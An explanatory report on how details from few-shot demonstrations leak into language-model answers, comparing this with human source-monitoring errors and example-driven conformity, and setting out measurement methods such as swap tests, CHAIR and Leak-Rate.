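# Why examples in a prompt leak into a model's answers, and whether this resembles human source confusion

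## What are demonstrations, and what does it mean for their content to leak?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People steer it with a prompt, which usually contains an instruction and some material to work on. Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with the answer the prompt's author wants. For example, a clinic that wants one-line summaries of patient notes can put three old notes and their summaries in the prompt, then add today's note. Sometimes a detail from one of the old notes turns up in the new summary as if it were a fact about today's patient. This is an example of leakage, which occurs when a detail that belongs to a demonstration appears in the answer as a claim about the current input, the text or image the user is asking about.

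### Zero-shot, few-shot and many-shot prompts

A demonstration is also called a "shot". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the terms most researchers still use. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit. For GPT-3 that was typically 10 to 100, because its context window, the most text it could take in at once, held only 2,048 tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one).

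Context windows have grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide gives a range from a little over 100,000 tokens to a million. The extra room made many-shot prompting possible, a term Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* for prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, went up to almost 2,000 demonstrations with images and kept "few-shot" for anything below 100. A shot count isn't always the total number of demonstrations, though. Upasani and colleagues had models sort banking requests into 77 categories and counted shots per category, so five shots meant 385 demonstrations.

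In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model, does change the weights, and Brown and colleagues say it typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. "Learning" may be too strong a word for the in-context method. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model acquires a new skill from the demonstrations or just recognises a pattern from its training.

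### An invented case

The clinic's prompt might look like this. The patients are made up, and the last summary is wrong.

| | Patient note | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Man, 34. Turned his left ankle playing football yesterday. Sprain. No known allergies. | 34-year-old man; sprained left ankle, one day; no known allergies. |
| Demonstration 2 | Woman, 61. Cough and fever for three days. Chest infection. Penicillin gave her a rash in 2015. | 61-year-old woman; chest infection, three days; allergic to penicillin. |
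| Demonstration 3 | Man, 47. Migraine since this morning, like his earlier ones. No known allergies. | 47-year-old man; migraine, under one day; no known allergies. |
| Current input and the model's answer | Man, 58. Cough and fever for four days. Chest infection. | 58-year-old man; chest infection, four days; allergic to penicillin. |

The man's note doesn't mention any allergies. The woman in the second demonstration has the allergy, and the summary wrongly lists it as his. A doctor who trusts the summary may needlessly avoid the most suitable antibiotic.

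*WangLab at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) describes a system that used a prompt much like this one to have GPT-4 turn conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. The prompt contained up to three example notes, an instruction to use them to decide the structure of the new note, and the instruction "Do not make up information." The WangLab team automatically selected example notes whose conversations most resembled the new one. This is sensible if the aim is a well-structured note, but it also fills the prompt with details from similar patients, which a reader is least likely to notice if they appear in the new note by mistake.

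### One sequence for everything

How could the woman's allergy get into the man's summary at all? Part of the answer lies in how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, takes in a prompt. It has no separate compartment for demonstrations. As Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, set out the standard procedure, the demonstrations and the current input go end to end into one string, and the model predicts the answer from the whole of it. For the clinic, the model is estimating

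P(answer | note 1, summary 1, note 2, summary 2, note 3, summary 3, new note)

where the bar means "given". It builds the answer one token at a time. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that handle images and text, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps, each of the form p(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i* − 1). So once the model has produced "chest infection, four days;", its choice of the next token can depend on everything earlier in the string. That includes a very similar phrase in the second demonstration, and the words "allergic to penicillin" that come right after it. The component that does the mixing is attention, the step in which a model weighs earlier parts of the prompt and combines information from them.

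Prompt writers do mark where the demonstrations stop. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for Claude models, recommends wrapping each demonstration in tags so that the model can tell it from the instructions. But tags are also tokens in the same string. They help the model tell where a detail belongs, but the model can still use that detail in its answer.

A vision-language model handles images in much the same way. It takes images and text together and answers in text. In the common design, the software cuts an image into small square patches, and an encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A component that Rostami (2026) calls the connector in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* then converts these lists into visual tokens, in the form the language model uses for words. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes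 the last step, in which the visual and text tokens join into one sequence that the language model processes together.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, 4,096 in all, and averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens in the prompt. Three demonstration images and one current image therefore take up 1,024 tokens in a single sequence, with the demonstrations' descriptions in between. If one of those descriptions mentions a dog and the model then reports a dog in a photograph of an empty kitchen, the demonstration's content has leaked into the answer, as in the penicillin example. Rostami notes that Flamingo, an early vision-language model, feeds image information in through extra attention layers instead of placing image tokens in the prompt.

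### What is easy to mistake for leakage

Most of what a model copies from demonstrations is meant to be copied. The summary of the 58-year-old opens with age and sex, is one line long and uses semicolons because the demonstrations do. In Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, the task is to extract a phone's specifications, and the single demonstration is about a Wi-Fi router and is included only to show that field names should be in lower case. The sample answer for the phone has lower-case field names and none of the router's specifications. Min and colleagues found that this sort of guidance accounts for much of the benefit of demonstrations, at least when the task is to choose among fixed answers. When they replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones, accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points on nearly all of the 12 models they tried. The layout, the set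 of possible answers and the kind of input text mattered more than whether the labels were correct.

The same words in a demonstration convey both format and content. All three of the clinic's demonstrations end with a statement about allergies, so the model was right to end its own summary with one. But that statement should have been "Allergies not recorded", and the penicillin it mentioned instead is leaked content.

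Classification tasks produce another kind of copying. Suppose the clinic wants each note marked "urgent" or "routine", and the model marks the man urgent because the woman with the similar complaint was urgent. The answer may be wrong, but "urgent" is one of the two permitted labels, not a private fact about her. This kind of copying can be strong. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) gave the model a demonstration identical to the product review it had to judge, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one. Two open models of the time, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, repeated the planted label in 82% and 88% of cases, and in 74% and 82% of cases when the label was wrong. These figures measure the copying of labels, and don't show how often details like the penicillin leak.

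Fabrication is a broader term than leakage. It covers any claim about the current input that the input does not support, wherever the claim came from. The man's false allergy is a fabrication that seems to have come from a demonstration. If the summary had called him a smoker when no smoker appeared in the prompt, that claim would more likely have come from the training data, which describes many smokers with chest infections. *R2D2* (2021) reports this kind of fabrication in an early system that wrote medical notes from lists of symptoms, drugs and conditions. The real notes in its training data often contained facts missing from the lists, so the system learned to add facts it had not been given. Penicillin allergy is common enough in medical text that the man's false allergy could also have come from training, and a single wrong summary is not enough to tell which source produced it.

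Researchers also use "leak" when a model reproduces test material from its training data rather than from demonstrations in the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answering a test question and then writing out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers, though none of them was in the prompt. In this report, "leakage" does not include material from training data.

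Finally, a model can misread the current input. If the man's note had included the line "wife allergic to penicillin", the model could have produced the same false summary from that line alone. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a real error of this type. When the researchers first asked GPT-4o for one-line summaries, it attributed events from a patient's past to the present visit. This could not have been leakage, because the prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no demonstrations. The researchers responded by adding some. People often use demonstrations to stop some other mistake, so the clinic cannot assume that leaving them out is safe.

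### A developer's report

A developer described an assistant that used GPT-3.5 to answer financial questions in an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Few-shot examples "leaking" into responses in Q&A system*. The prompt contained demonstrations, meant to guide the format of the responses, followed by the data for the current question. The developer instructed the model to use only the last dataset and to return "answer not found" if it did not contain the answer. Occasionally, when the answer was missing, the model gave a fact from the demonstrations instead.

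In the developer's case, as in the clinic's, the current input lacks a piece of information that the format calls for, and a demonstration contains information of the right type. The developer's prompt also included an explicit instruction for handling the missing information, but the model sometimes ignored it.

One person who replied blamed the chat format. He said developers often present demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation, and unless something marks them as examples, the model will treat the conversation as real and its information as current. He suggested labelling the demonstrations or making their information useless, for instance by setting them in the economy of Uranus. Another had used mathematical equations in his demonstrations and found that these also leaked occasionally. He switched to a demonstration in which a user asks for today's date, because a leak would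 then at least be true. A commenter in the thread *Trying out the new AI models*, on the forum of the discussion software maker Discourse, calls the problem "contamination" and similarly says that the model can mistake an example for something the user actually said.

These anecdotes show that developers have run into leakage and found it a nuisance, but not how often it happens. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and one person in the OpenAI thread remarked that models had already become much more reliable at following instructions. The companies' guides still advise some caution. Anthropic tells developers to vary their demonstrations so that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns, and Google Cloud warns that with too many demonstrations a model may overfit, meaning that it sticks too closely to the examples it has seen. Neither guide specifically mentions leakage of facts. *Revisiting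 LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) comes slightly closer, listing distraction from the target problem and the length of the prompt as the two main reasons demonstrations sometimes cause errors.

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* reports an error similar to the forum case. When the researchers typed in medical notes by hand, one after another, the models sometimes answered from an earlier prompt, especially if the notes were similar. This is not leakage as defined above, because the material came from a previous request rather than a demonstration, but it is the same sort of mistake about whose facts are whose.

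People make that mistake too. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the mental processes by which a person judges where a remembered item came from. When these processes fail, the person can remember the item but assign it to the wrong origin, which is called source misattribution. For example, a tired doctor might recall a penicillin allergy from the morning's clinic and attach it to the wrong patient. In writing, the doctor's error and the model's would look the same. The question is whether the processes behind them have anything in common, and whether what helps the doctor would also help the model.

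## How do people lose track of where information came from?

Psychologists often analyse errors like the tired doctor's with a framework from *Source Monitoring* (1993), in which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay reviewed research on how people decide where their memories, knowledge and beliefs came from.

### Memories carry no source label

Johnson and colleagues' central claim is that people infer where a memory came from while remembering it, using the qualities of the memory, because it does not usually come with a label giving its origin. The evidence can be perceptual (the sound of a voice or the colour of a page), contextual (the time and place), semantic (what the remembered thing was about) or emotional. A memory can also include traces of the effort of working something out or straining to picture it, which suggest that the item came from the person's own thinking.

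Suppose the doctor remembers a hoarse voice describing a rash from penicillin, and a wet umbrella against the desk. Those details point to one consultation. If she remembers only that somebody with a chest infection was allergic to penicillin, that description also fits the patient in front of her, who has a chest infection.

According to Johnson and colleagues, people usually make these judgements quickly, using rules of thumb such as "if I can picture it vividly, I probably saw it". They can also check more slowly, by trying to recall something else from the same occasion or by asking whether the supposed origin is plausible. The doctor might reason that this man has never been to the clinic before, so he can't be the patient she is thinking of. How much people check depends on their purpose. Someone telling a story at dinner may be content with a vague sense of having read it somewhere,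 but should check more carefully when testifying in court.

A person can therefore be wrong about where a memory came from because the memory lacks the details that would identify its source, or because she doesn't check the details that are available.

Twelve years earlier, in *Reality Monitoring* (1981), Johnson and Raye had studied a special case, which is how people tell what they perceived from what they only imagined or thought, as when they wonder whether they locked the door or just meant to. They proposed that memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. These differences hold only on average, since a vivid daydream can contain more sensory detail than a glimpse of a real event, and an idea that arrives without effort leaves few signs that the person came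 up with it. The 1993 framework applies the same reasoning to telling apart two outside sources, such as two patients, or two inner ones, such as what a person said aloud and what she only thought of saying.

### What makes confusion more likely

If people infer a source from the qualities of a memory, they should more easily confuse sources that leave similar memories. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988) tested this in *The Consequences for Memory of Imagining in Another Person's Voice*. Participants heard another person say some words and imagined other words. They later had more trouble telling the heard words from the imagined ones if they had imagined them in that person's voice instead of their own. By the same reasoning, a doctor should mix up two patients with chest infections more easily than a patient with a chest infection and one with a sprained ankle.

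Suggestion after an event is another cause. Witnesses often report an object that was absent from the event but that someone mentioned to them afterwards, even when they watched the event and only read about the object. This doesn't prove that they have confused two sources, because they may have no memory of that part of the scene and simply trust the questioner. *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory* (Zaragoza and Lane, 1994) therefore tested whether people come to believe they saw the suggested objects. In each of five experiments, participants watched slides of an event, received misinformation about it and then took a test of where the suggested items had come from.

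Misled participants sometimes claimed to remember seeing things that the researchers had only suggested. But the size of the effect varied, and Zaragoza and Lane concluded that suggestion does not inevitably produce it. Misinformation in questions about the event led to more of these errors than misinformation in a narrative. One explanation is that people reconstruct the scene to answer a question and picture the suggested object in it. Their memory of the object then has the visual detail that normally indicates perception. Some wrong answers on a source test are just guesses, and researchers can estimate how many with a multinomial statistical model. Warnings or a differently worded test can also lower the error rate.

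Confusion also grows with the amount of related material. In one procedure, participants study words such as "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream", all associated with "sleep", which is not on the list. Many people later recall "sleep" anyway. *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995) popularized the procedure and reported that participants recalled the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. *Associative Processes in False Recall and False Recognition* (Robinson and Roediger, 1997) varied the number of associated words from 3 to 15. False recall of the missing word rose with the number of associates, even as people correctly recalled a smaller share of the words they had studied.

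A longer list is also harder to remember, so Robinson and Roediger ran a second experiment in which they added unrelated filler words to make every list the same length. The fillers made people worse at recalling the associates but did not reduce false recall, which depended on how many related words people had studied. A common explanation is that each associate brings "sleep" to mind, and people later mistake having thought of the word for having heard it. False recall would then be a failure of reality monitoring.

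### Drawing after seeing examples

A model answering a few-shot prompt produces something new after taking in some examples, whereas witnesses and list learners try to report the past. The closest human experiments also ask people to create something new after seeing examples. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) had students design creatures for an imaginary planet and new toys for a toy company. The students were asked for as many new and different ideas as possible in 20 minutes, and could not use anything that already existed.

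In the first experiment, 50 of the 94 students looked at three example drawings for 90 seconds before each task, and the other 44 sat quietly. Every example creature had four legs, antennae and a tail. Every example toy used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity. To measure conformity, the researchers calculated the proportion of each student's designs that had each shared feature, then averaged the three proportions. A student who drew four creatures, two with tails and none with antennae or four legs, would score 0.50 for tails and 0.17 overall.

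Seeing the examples raised average conformity from 0.22 to 0.35 for toys and from 0.11 to 0.24 for creatures. Both increases were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would seldom produce gaps so large. The proportion of toys with a ball rose from 0.11 to 0.31 and the proportion of creatures with a tail from 0.15 to 0.37, but the increases for electronics and four legs were too small to rule out chance. The examples did not change how many designs students produced, which was about three per task in both groups.

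The second experiment, with 91 students, tested whether the effect fades. Students in the examples group saw all six drawings at the start, so 23 minutes passed between one set and its task. Conformity for toys was 0.31 without the delay and 0.32 with it. For creatures it fell from 0.42 to 0.26, but students who saw no examples also drew fewer of these features when creatures came second (0.10, against 0.19 when creatures came first), so the drop is not clear evidence of fading. Smith and colleagues found no significant evidence that the delay weakened the examples' influence.

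The students may have thought they were supposed to imitate what they saw. The third experiment tested this using only creatures, with 20 students in each of four groups.

| Group | Further instruction | Overall conformity |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None | 0.16 |
| Examples | None | 0.25 |
| Examples, told to differ | Such examples restrict creativity; make your ideas as different as possible | 0.33 |
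| Examples, told to conform | These are some of the best ideas; produce ideas like them without copying exactly | 0.44 |

Students who saw no examples scored significantly lower than the other three groups combined, and significantly lower than the students told to differ. The evidence from directly comparing 0.16 with 0.25 was weaker. Smith and colleagues call that difference marginal, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, and a two-sided test on their figures gives about 0.12. Telling students to conform raised the score significantly above 0.25. Telling them to differ did not significantly change the score, so the result shows that the instruction failed to stop the borrowing, but not that it backfired.

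Smith and colleagues concluded that the borrowing was unintentional. If students had already been trying to imitate the examples, telling them to imitate should have made little difference, and telling them to differ should have worked. The argument is reasonable, but groups of 20 are small, and "as different as possible" is vague. A student could give a creature six eyes and a glass body, think she had followed the instruction, and still add a tail. *Design Fixation* (1991), an earlier study that Smith and colleagues cite, addresses part of this objection. Jansson and Smith showed engineering students and professional designers an example before asking them to design things such as a spill-proof cup. Their designs included features of the example even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to use those features.

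### More examples, repeated examples and trusted examples

Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996) extended the creature task in *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* and varied the number of examples. According to Oliva's summary in *Examining creativity* (2024), people conformed more when they saw more examples, and also when there was a delay between seeing the examples and drawing. Oliva reports the direction of these effects but not their size. The effect of seeing more examples is the closest human parallel to adding examples to a prompt, but the study doesn't show whether conformity keeps increasing beyond a handful of them.

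The extra borrowing did not replace people's most original ideas. In *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) report that Marsh, Landau and Hicks also counted the other features in each drawing. People who had seen examples drew fewer common features, such as noses and mouths, but no fewer unusual ones, such as propellers.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran their own version online with 81 people and two seven-minute drawing sessions. People who saw no examples included an average of 0.39 of the three shared features in each drawing. The average was 0.57 for those who saw three examples before the first session, and 0.64 for those who saw the same three again before the second. The difference between seeing the examples once and twice is small, and it doesn't show the effect of a greater variety of examples. Independent raters judged the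 drawings from both groups that saw examples more creative than those from people who saw none.

*Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a review of 43 design studies, found that examples led people to produce more ideas related to the examples, in fewer categories, but that the ideas were more novel. Copying a feature such as antennae from an example can therefore be a good start for a drawing, but copying an allergy from an example into a medical summary has no such benefit.

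People's beliefs about who made an example also affect how much they borrow from it. Cook (2002), in *How Evaluations of Recent Experience Constrain Creative Activities*, showed students identical toy drawings and attributed them either to a successful toy designer or to a chef who knew nothing about toys. Drawings of creatures were attributed either to an evolutionary biologist or to a group of teenagers with no relevant expertise. All the students who saw examples were told not to copy them, yet they conformed to them most when they believed an expert had made them. The students used information about the source to decide how good the examples were, but it did not stop them from borrowing.

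### Inventing words from paired examples

The examples in the drawing studies were finished products, but *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) used examples that paired an input with an answer, as demonstrations in a prompt do. Students heard that a computer program was inventing new words to replace everyday ones. For each of six categories, such as fruit or weapons, they saw six English words paired with the program's inventions, for five seconds a pair. They then had a minute to invent words for two more members of the category, and were told not to copy or use any aspect of the examples.

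The invented words followed hidden rules. Every word for a fruit, for example, had one syllable and three letters and ended in D. Students who saw these consistent sets matched a category's rules 37% of the time, against 16% for students who saw no examples. A third group saw the same words shuffled between categories, so that the words for fruit no longer shared a pattern. They matched the original rules only 18% of the time, so the consistency of the examples mattered. But this group still borrowed from the examples, since 47% of their words had an ending used somewhere in the experiment, compared with 35% for students who saw no examples.

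In a second experiment, students saw all 36 pairs before inventing any words of their own. The effect shrank to 21% against 17%, but was still significant. Students could recall only about 2% of the program's words, yet they still reproduced features of words they could no longer remember. The delay reduced borrowing here, made no clear difference to the drawings in Smith and colleagues' study, and increased borrowing in the 1996 study. One possible reason for the disagreement is that forgetting the examples reduces borrowing, while forgetting where a feature came from increases it. Nonsense words are especially easy to forget, which may explain why borrowing fell in this experiment.

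In the third experiment, 21 students could see the pairs on the screen while they invented their words, and 23 could not because the researchers had hidden them. The first group's words matched the rules 29% of the time, and the second group's 28%. Students with the pairs in view could have checked whether their words ended like those on the screen, but either they didn't or it didn't help. They did learn more, and at the end they could state 53% of the rules, compared with 43% in the other group. A model's demonstrations also stay in its prompt while it writes, and this experiment suggests that, at least for people, keeping examples available is not enough to prevent borrowing.

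This resembles leakage only in part, because the students carried over the length and endings of words, which are closer to the format of a demonstration than to a fact such as the penicillin allergy. Marsh and colleagues designed the study partly in response to work by Tenpenny and colleagues (1998), who found that people did not reproduce whole invented words they had met earlier. Evidently, people can carry over general patterns without reproducing specific unfamiliar items.

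### A theme that no example contains

Examples can also lead people to produce details that the examples don't contain. Marsh, Landau and Hicks found in 1996 that people borrowed much less from examples whose shared features seldom occur together in nature, such as antennae and claws. Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999), in *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, instead chose features that all suggest hostility. They showed 23 students drawings of three creatures with fangs, spikes and weapons, and told them not to copy any aspect of the drawings. Another 21 students saw no examples.

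The students who saw the hostile creatures drew fangs, spikes and weapons more often (an average score of 0.09 against 0.01). They also drew more horns, claws and protective coverings such as armour (the score rose from 0.03 to 0.12). The examples had none of these features in common. The students seem to have picked up the idea of a hostile creature and then found their own ways to express it.

Ideas also carried over from sentences. In a second experiment, some students unscrambled hostile sentences, such as "Smash the rusty lock", and drew creatures 12 minutes later without seeing any examples. Their score for horns, claws and coverings was 0.18, compared with 0.05 after neutral sentences. Other students only counted syllables in the scrambled hostile sentences and scored 0.04, so the effect came from the meaning of the sentences rather than from exposure to the words. In a third experiment,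 seeing neutral example creatures after the hostile sentences removed most of the effect. The score was 0.04 with neutral examples and 0.13 with hostile ones.

Only four of the 142 students who saw the hostile examples across the three experiments mentioned hostility and could name even one of the shared features. An outside reader might also miss the examples' influence when comparing them with a drawing feature by feature, because none of the examples had horns. The equivalent in the clinic would be a summary that gives a man a latex allergy after demonstrations about penicillin and aspirin. The demonstrations may well have caused this fabrication, but it would not count as leakage because none of them mentions latex.

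### Borrowing is not the same as a false belief

A student who adds a tail to her creature makes no claim about where the idea came from, and she may know that the examples had tails. Unwanted borrowing is therefore not the same as a false belief about an idea's source. The conformity scores can't show that anyone held such a belief, so a researcher has to ask students where their ideas came from.

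*The Contribution of Inadequate Source Monitoring to Unconscious Plagiarism During Idea Generation* (Marsh, Landau and Hicks, 1997) reports a study in which small groups thought of ways to improve their university and reduce traffic accidents. A week later, each person had to produce four ideas on each topic that nobody had offered before. About 20% of these ideas came from the first session. The researchers then showed people the old ideas mixed with new ones and asked whether each was their own, someone else's or new. Plagiarism on this test ranged from under 1% to a few percent.

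Most of the information needed to avoid copying was therefore in memory, but people did not consult it while they were thinking of ideas. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, this is still a failure of source monitoring, because people presented an old idea as new without checking where it came from. It differs from the error Zaragoza and Lane studied, in which a witness is asked directly about the source and still says she saw the object. The tired doctor could have made either error in her summary. If a colleague asked her which patient had mentioned penicillin, she might correct herself at once, or she might name the wrong man.

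## How can a leaked detail be told apart from an ordinary fabrication?

The clinic has to look at many summaries, because it can't tell from one false summary whether the man's penicillin allergy came from a demonstration or from training. When fabrication increases as developers add demonstrations, there are several possible explanations besides leakage, which developers often suspect.

### Why a rising fabrication rate is not enough

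Suppose the clinic goes from three demonstrations to thirty and then finds more summaries with false statements. If the new demonstrations have longer summaries than the old ones, the model will probably write longer summaries too, which contain more statements that could be false. For example, if each statement independently had a 5% chance of being false, 14% of three-statement summaries would contain at least one falsehood, compared with 26% of six-statement summaries, even though the error rate per statement would be the same.

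The style of the demonstrations can also prompt a fabrication without supplying its content. If every demonstration ends by naming an allergy, the model may name one for a patient whose note mentions none, and choose the allergy that appeared most often in its training data.

Models fabricate details even without examples in the prompt. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested captioning models that received only an image, and found that 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. One caption described a nonexistent fork beside a plate of broccoli. A separate model that predicted objects from the image alone did not list a fork, but a language model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word. The error therefore seems to come more from common word patterns than from misreading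 the image.

Shukor, Rame and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Task Performance* that vision-language models invented objects more often when given more than four demonstrations, even as their captions became more similar to human ones. The invented objects could have leaked from the demonstrations, but they could also be a side effect of the change in style.

Checking whether each false detail appears in the demonstrations gives limited evidence of a leak, because matches also happen by chance. If one note in ten mentions a penicillin allergy, the chance that at least one demonstration mentions it is 27% with three demonstrations and 96% with thirty. A model that invented penicillin allergies purely from training would appear to leak more as demonstrations were added. Choosing demonstrations that resemble the current input, as the WangLab team did, makes chance matches even more likely.

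### The swap test

A better method is to plant a distinctive detail in one demonstration, replace it with another in a second version of the prompt, and compare the answers. The clinic could make the woman in the second demonstration allergic to cefaclor, a less common antibiotic, and then change cefaclor to doxycycline in both her note and her summary. The instructions, the other demonstrations, their order, the current note and the model's settings all stay the same. The current note must not mention either drug. Leakage is then

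P(detail in answer | detail in a demonstration) − P(detail in answer | detail absent from all demonstrations)

where "detail in answer" means that the answer asserts the detail about the current patient. A search for the word isn't enough, since "no record of a cefaclor allergy" contains it too.

Suppose the clinic runs 200 notes that don't mention allergies through both versions of the prompt. The summaries wrongly report a cefaclor allergy in 18 of 200 cases when the demonstration includes cefaclor, and in 2 of 200 when it doesn't. Leakage is 9% minus 1%, or 8 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 4 to 12 points. The 2 cases estimate how often the model would have named cefaclor anyway, so the demonstration probably accounts for about 16 of the 18 false allergies, though the clinic can't tell which 16. The clinic can get a second estimate of leakage from the same summaries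 by counting false doxycycline allergies.

The detail can be too common or too strange. A common allergy such as penicillin will turn up often in both groups, which makes a difference harder to detect. A very strange one may leak less than an ordinary one, just as people borrowed less from example creatures with unnatural combinations of features.

The swap also misses any influence that both versions share. If reading about any drug allergy makes the model more likely to invent one, invented latex allergies will increase equally in both groups, and the subtraction will cancel the increase. To measure that broader effect, the clinic would need a third version in which the woman has no allergy. The effect resembles the one in the experiment where students who saw creatures with fangs and spikes drew horns.

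When a prompt contains thirty demonstrations instead of three, each planted detail might leak less often, while the total number of leaked details rises because there are more to leak. To see both trends, a researcher would have to plant a different detail in every demonstration, and vary the order of the demonstrations so that the effect of position isn't confused with the effect of their number.

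### CHAIR counts invented objects

Most published studies use other measures. For image captions the usual one is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

One model in their study described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the caption's three objects is invented, so its CHAIRi is 0.33 and its CHAIRs is 1. Longer captions can raise CHAIRs even when CHAIRi stays the same, as in the calculation with three and six statements. Shukor and colleagues reported CHAIRs.

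Rohrbach and colleagues limited CHAIR to 80 types of object labelled in the MSCOCO photo collection, with a list of synonyms so that "player", for example, counts as a person. An object counts as present if it is in either the image labels or the captions people wrote for the image, because using only one of these sources led to real objects being marked as invented. CHAIR doesn't count invented objects outside the 80 types, or wrong colours and actions. It also doesn't identify where an invented object came from, but a researcher could still use it in a swap test. They could replace a demonstration that has an umbrella in its picture and caption with a similar one showing a kite, and compare how often the model's captions mention an umbrella that isn't in the picture being described.

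### Leak-Rate compares an answer with a control

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) studies "semantic leakage", in which a word in the prompt shifts the answer towards related ideas that should not affect it. Given "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", GPT-4o answered "eucalyptus leaves". The control prompt was just "His favorite food is".

Their measure, Leak-Rate, uses software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. A pair of prompts scores 1 if the answer to the koala prompt is closer to "koalas" than the control answer is, 0 if it is further, and 0.5 if they tie. Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. A model with no semantic leakage should score about 50%, since either answer is equally likely to be closer.

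A Leak-Rate of 75% can occur when only half of the answers leaked, if the rest split evenly by chance. A tiny difference in similarity counts as much as a large one, and the result depends on how similarity is measured. GPT-4o scored 70.4%, 76.9% and 85.0% with three different methods. When Gonen and colleagues asked two people to judge the answers, the correlation between their judgements was 0.68, but their average correlation with one of the automatic methods was only 0.39.

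Legitimate repetition can also count as leakage. In one prompt from Smilga's *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025), a house is painted green, and the model continues by mentioning a "green house". The phrase sensibly refers to the same house, but it still raises the leakage score. Smilga found that one small model's high Leak-Rate came mostly from repeating words in the prompt.

The control prompt in the koala example removes a whole sentence, so it changes the prompt's length and structure as well as the concept. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) comes closer to a swap test. Its work on gender stereotypes compares prompts such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with a generic version, "Someone was walking down the street", and subtracts the rate of stereotyped answers to the generic version from the rate with the concept. For concepts associated with women, the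 person was female in 34.8% of answers with the concept and 14.2% without it, a difference of 20.6 points.

The match is still imperfect. Chen and colleagues report that even gender-neutral concepts made female pronouns slightly more likely than the generic wording did. Swapping one specific place for another would avoid some of this problem.

They also used Leak-Rate with prompts that state a fact about one person and ask about another, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leak-Rate stayed above 50% for all nine models. The clinic's error has the same structure, in that one patient's allergy affects another's summary. But the sentence about Henry is not a demonstration, and an answer naming a food that suggests koalas does not falsely report that Michael likes them.

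### Copy rate and shuffled labels

Rostami measured copying in tasks where a vision-language model sorted images into four classes. The copy rate is the share of predictions that match the label of the most recent demonstration. Even a perfect model would have a copy rate of about 25% if the four classes were equally common, because that label would be the right answer about a quarter of the time. Only a rate well above 25% suggests copying. The measure doesn't count labels copied from earlier demonstrations.

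Rostami added a control that keeps the demonstration images but shuffles their labels. If accuracy barely changes, the model is not using the link between each image and its label. But this result alone can't distinguish a model that ignores the demonstrations from one that always repeats the last label, because always repeating the last label would be right about a quarter of the time with or without shuffling. Rostami therefore takes a high copy rate combined with little effect from shuffling as a sign that the model is following the format or the latest example. Rostami also counts outputs that match no label separately, so that garbled text isn't counted as a wrong judgement.

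A third condition replaces the class names with arbitrary words such as "blorp". Rostami uses it to test whether a model can learn a new rule, but it also shows why distinctive details are useful. A model that answers "blorp" almost certainly got the word from the prompt. But none of these measures covers facts in free text.

### How psychologists separate memory from guessing

Memory researchers have a similar problem, because a person who names the right source may simply have guessed well. In a standard test, people study items from two sources, A and B, then see the old items mixed with new ones and say whether each came from A, came from B or is new. In 1990 Batchelder and Riefer proposed a multinomial model of these answers, which treats each one as the end of a chain of possible events. For an item that really came from A,

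P(says A | source A) = Dd + D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

*Does sleep benefit source memory?* (Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann, 2024) uses a later version that has the same equation for old items but adds a chance of positively recognising that an item is new.

| Symbol | Probability that the person | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D | recognises an old item | 0.8 |
| d | remembers its source, having recognised it | 0.5 |
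| a | guesses A for a recognised item whose source she can't remember | 0.5 |
| b | guesses "old" for an item she doesn't recognise | 0.4 |
| g | guesses A for an item she only guessed was old | 0.5 |

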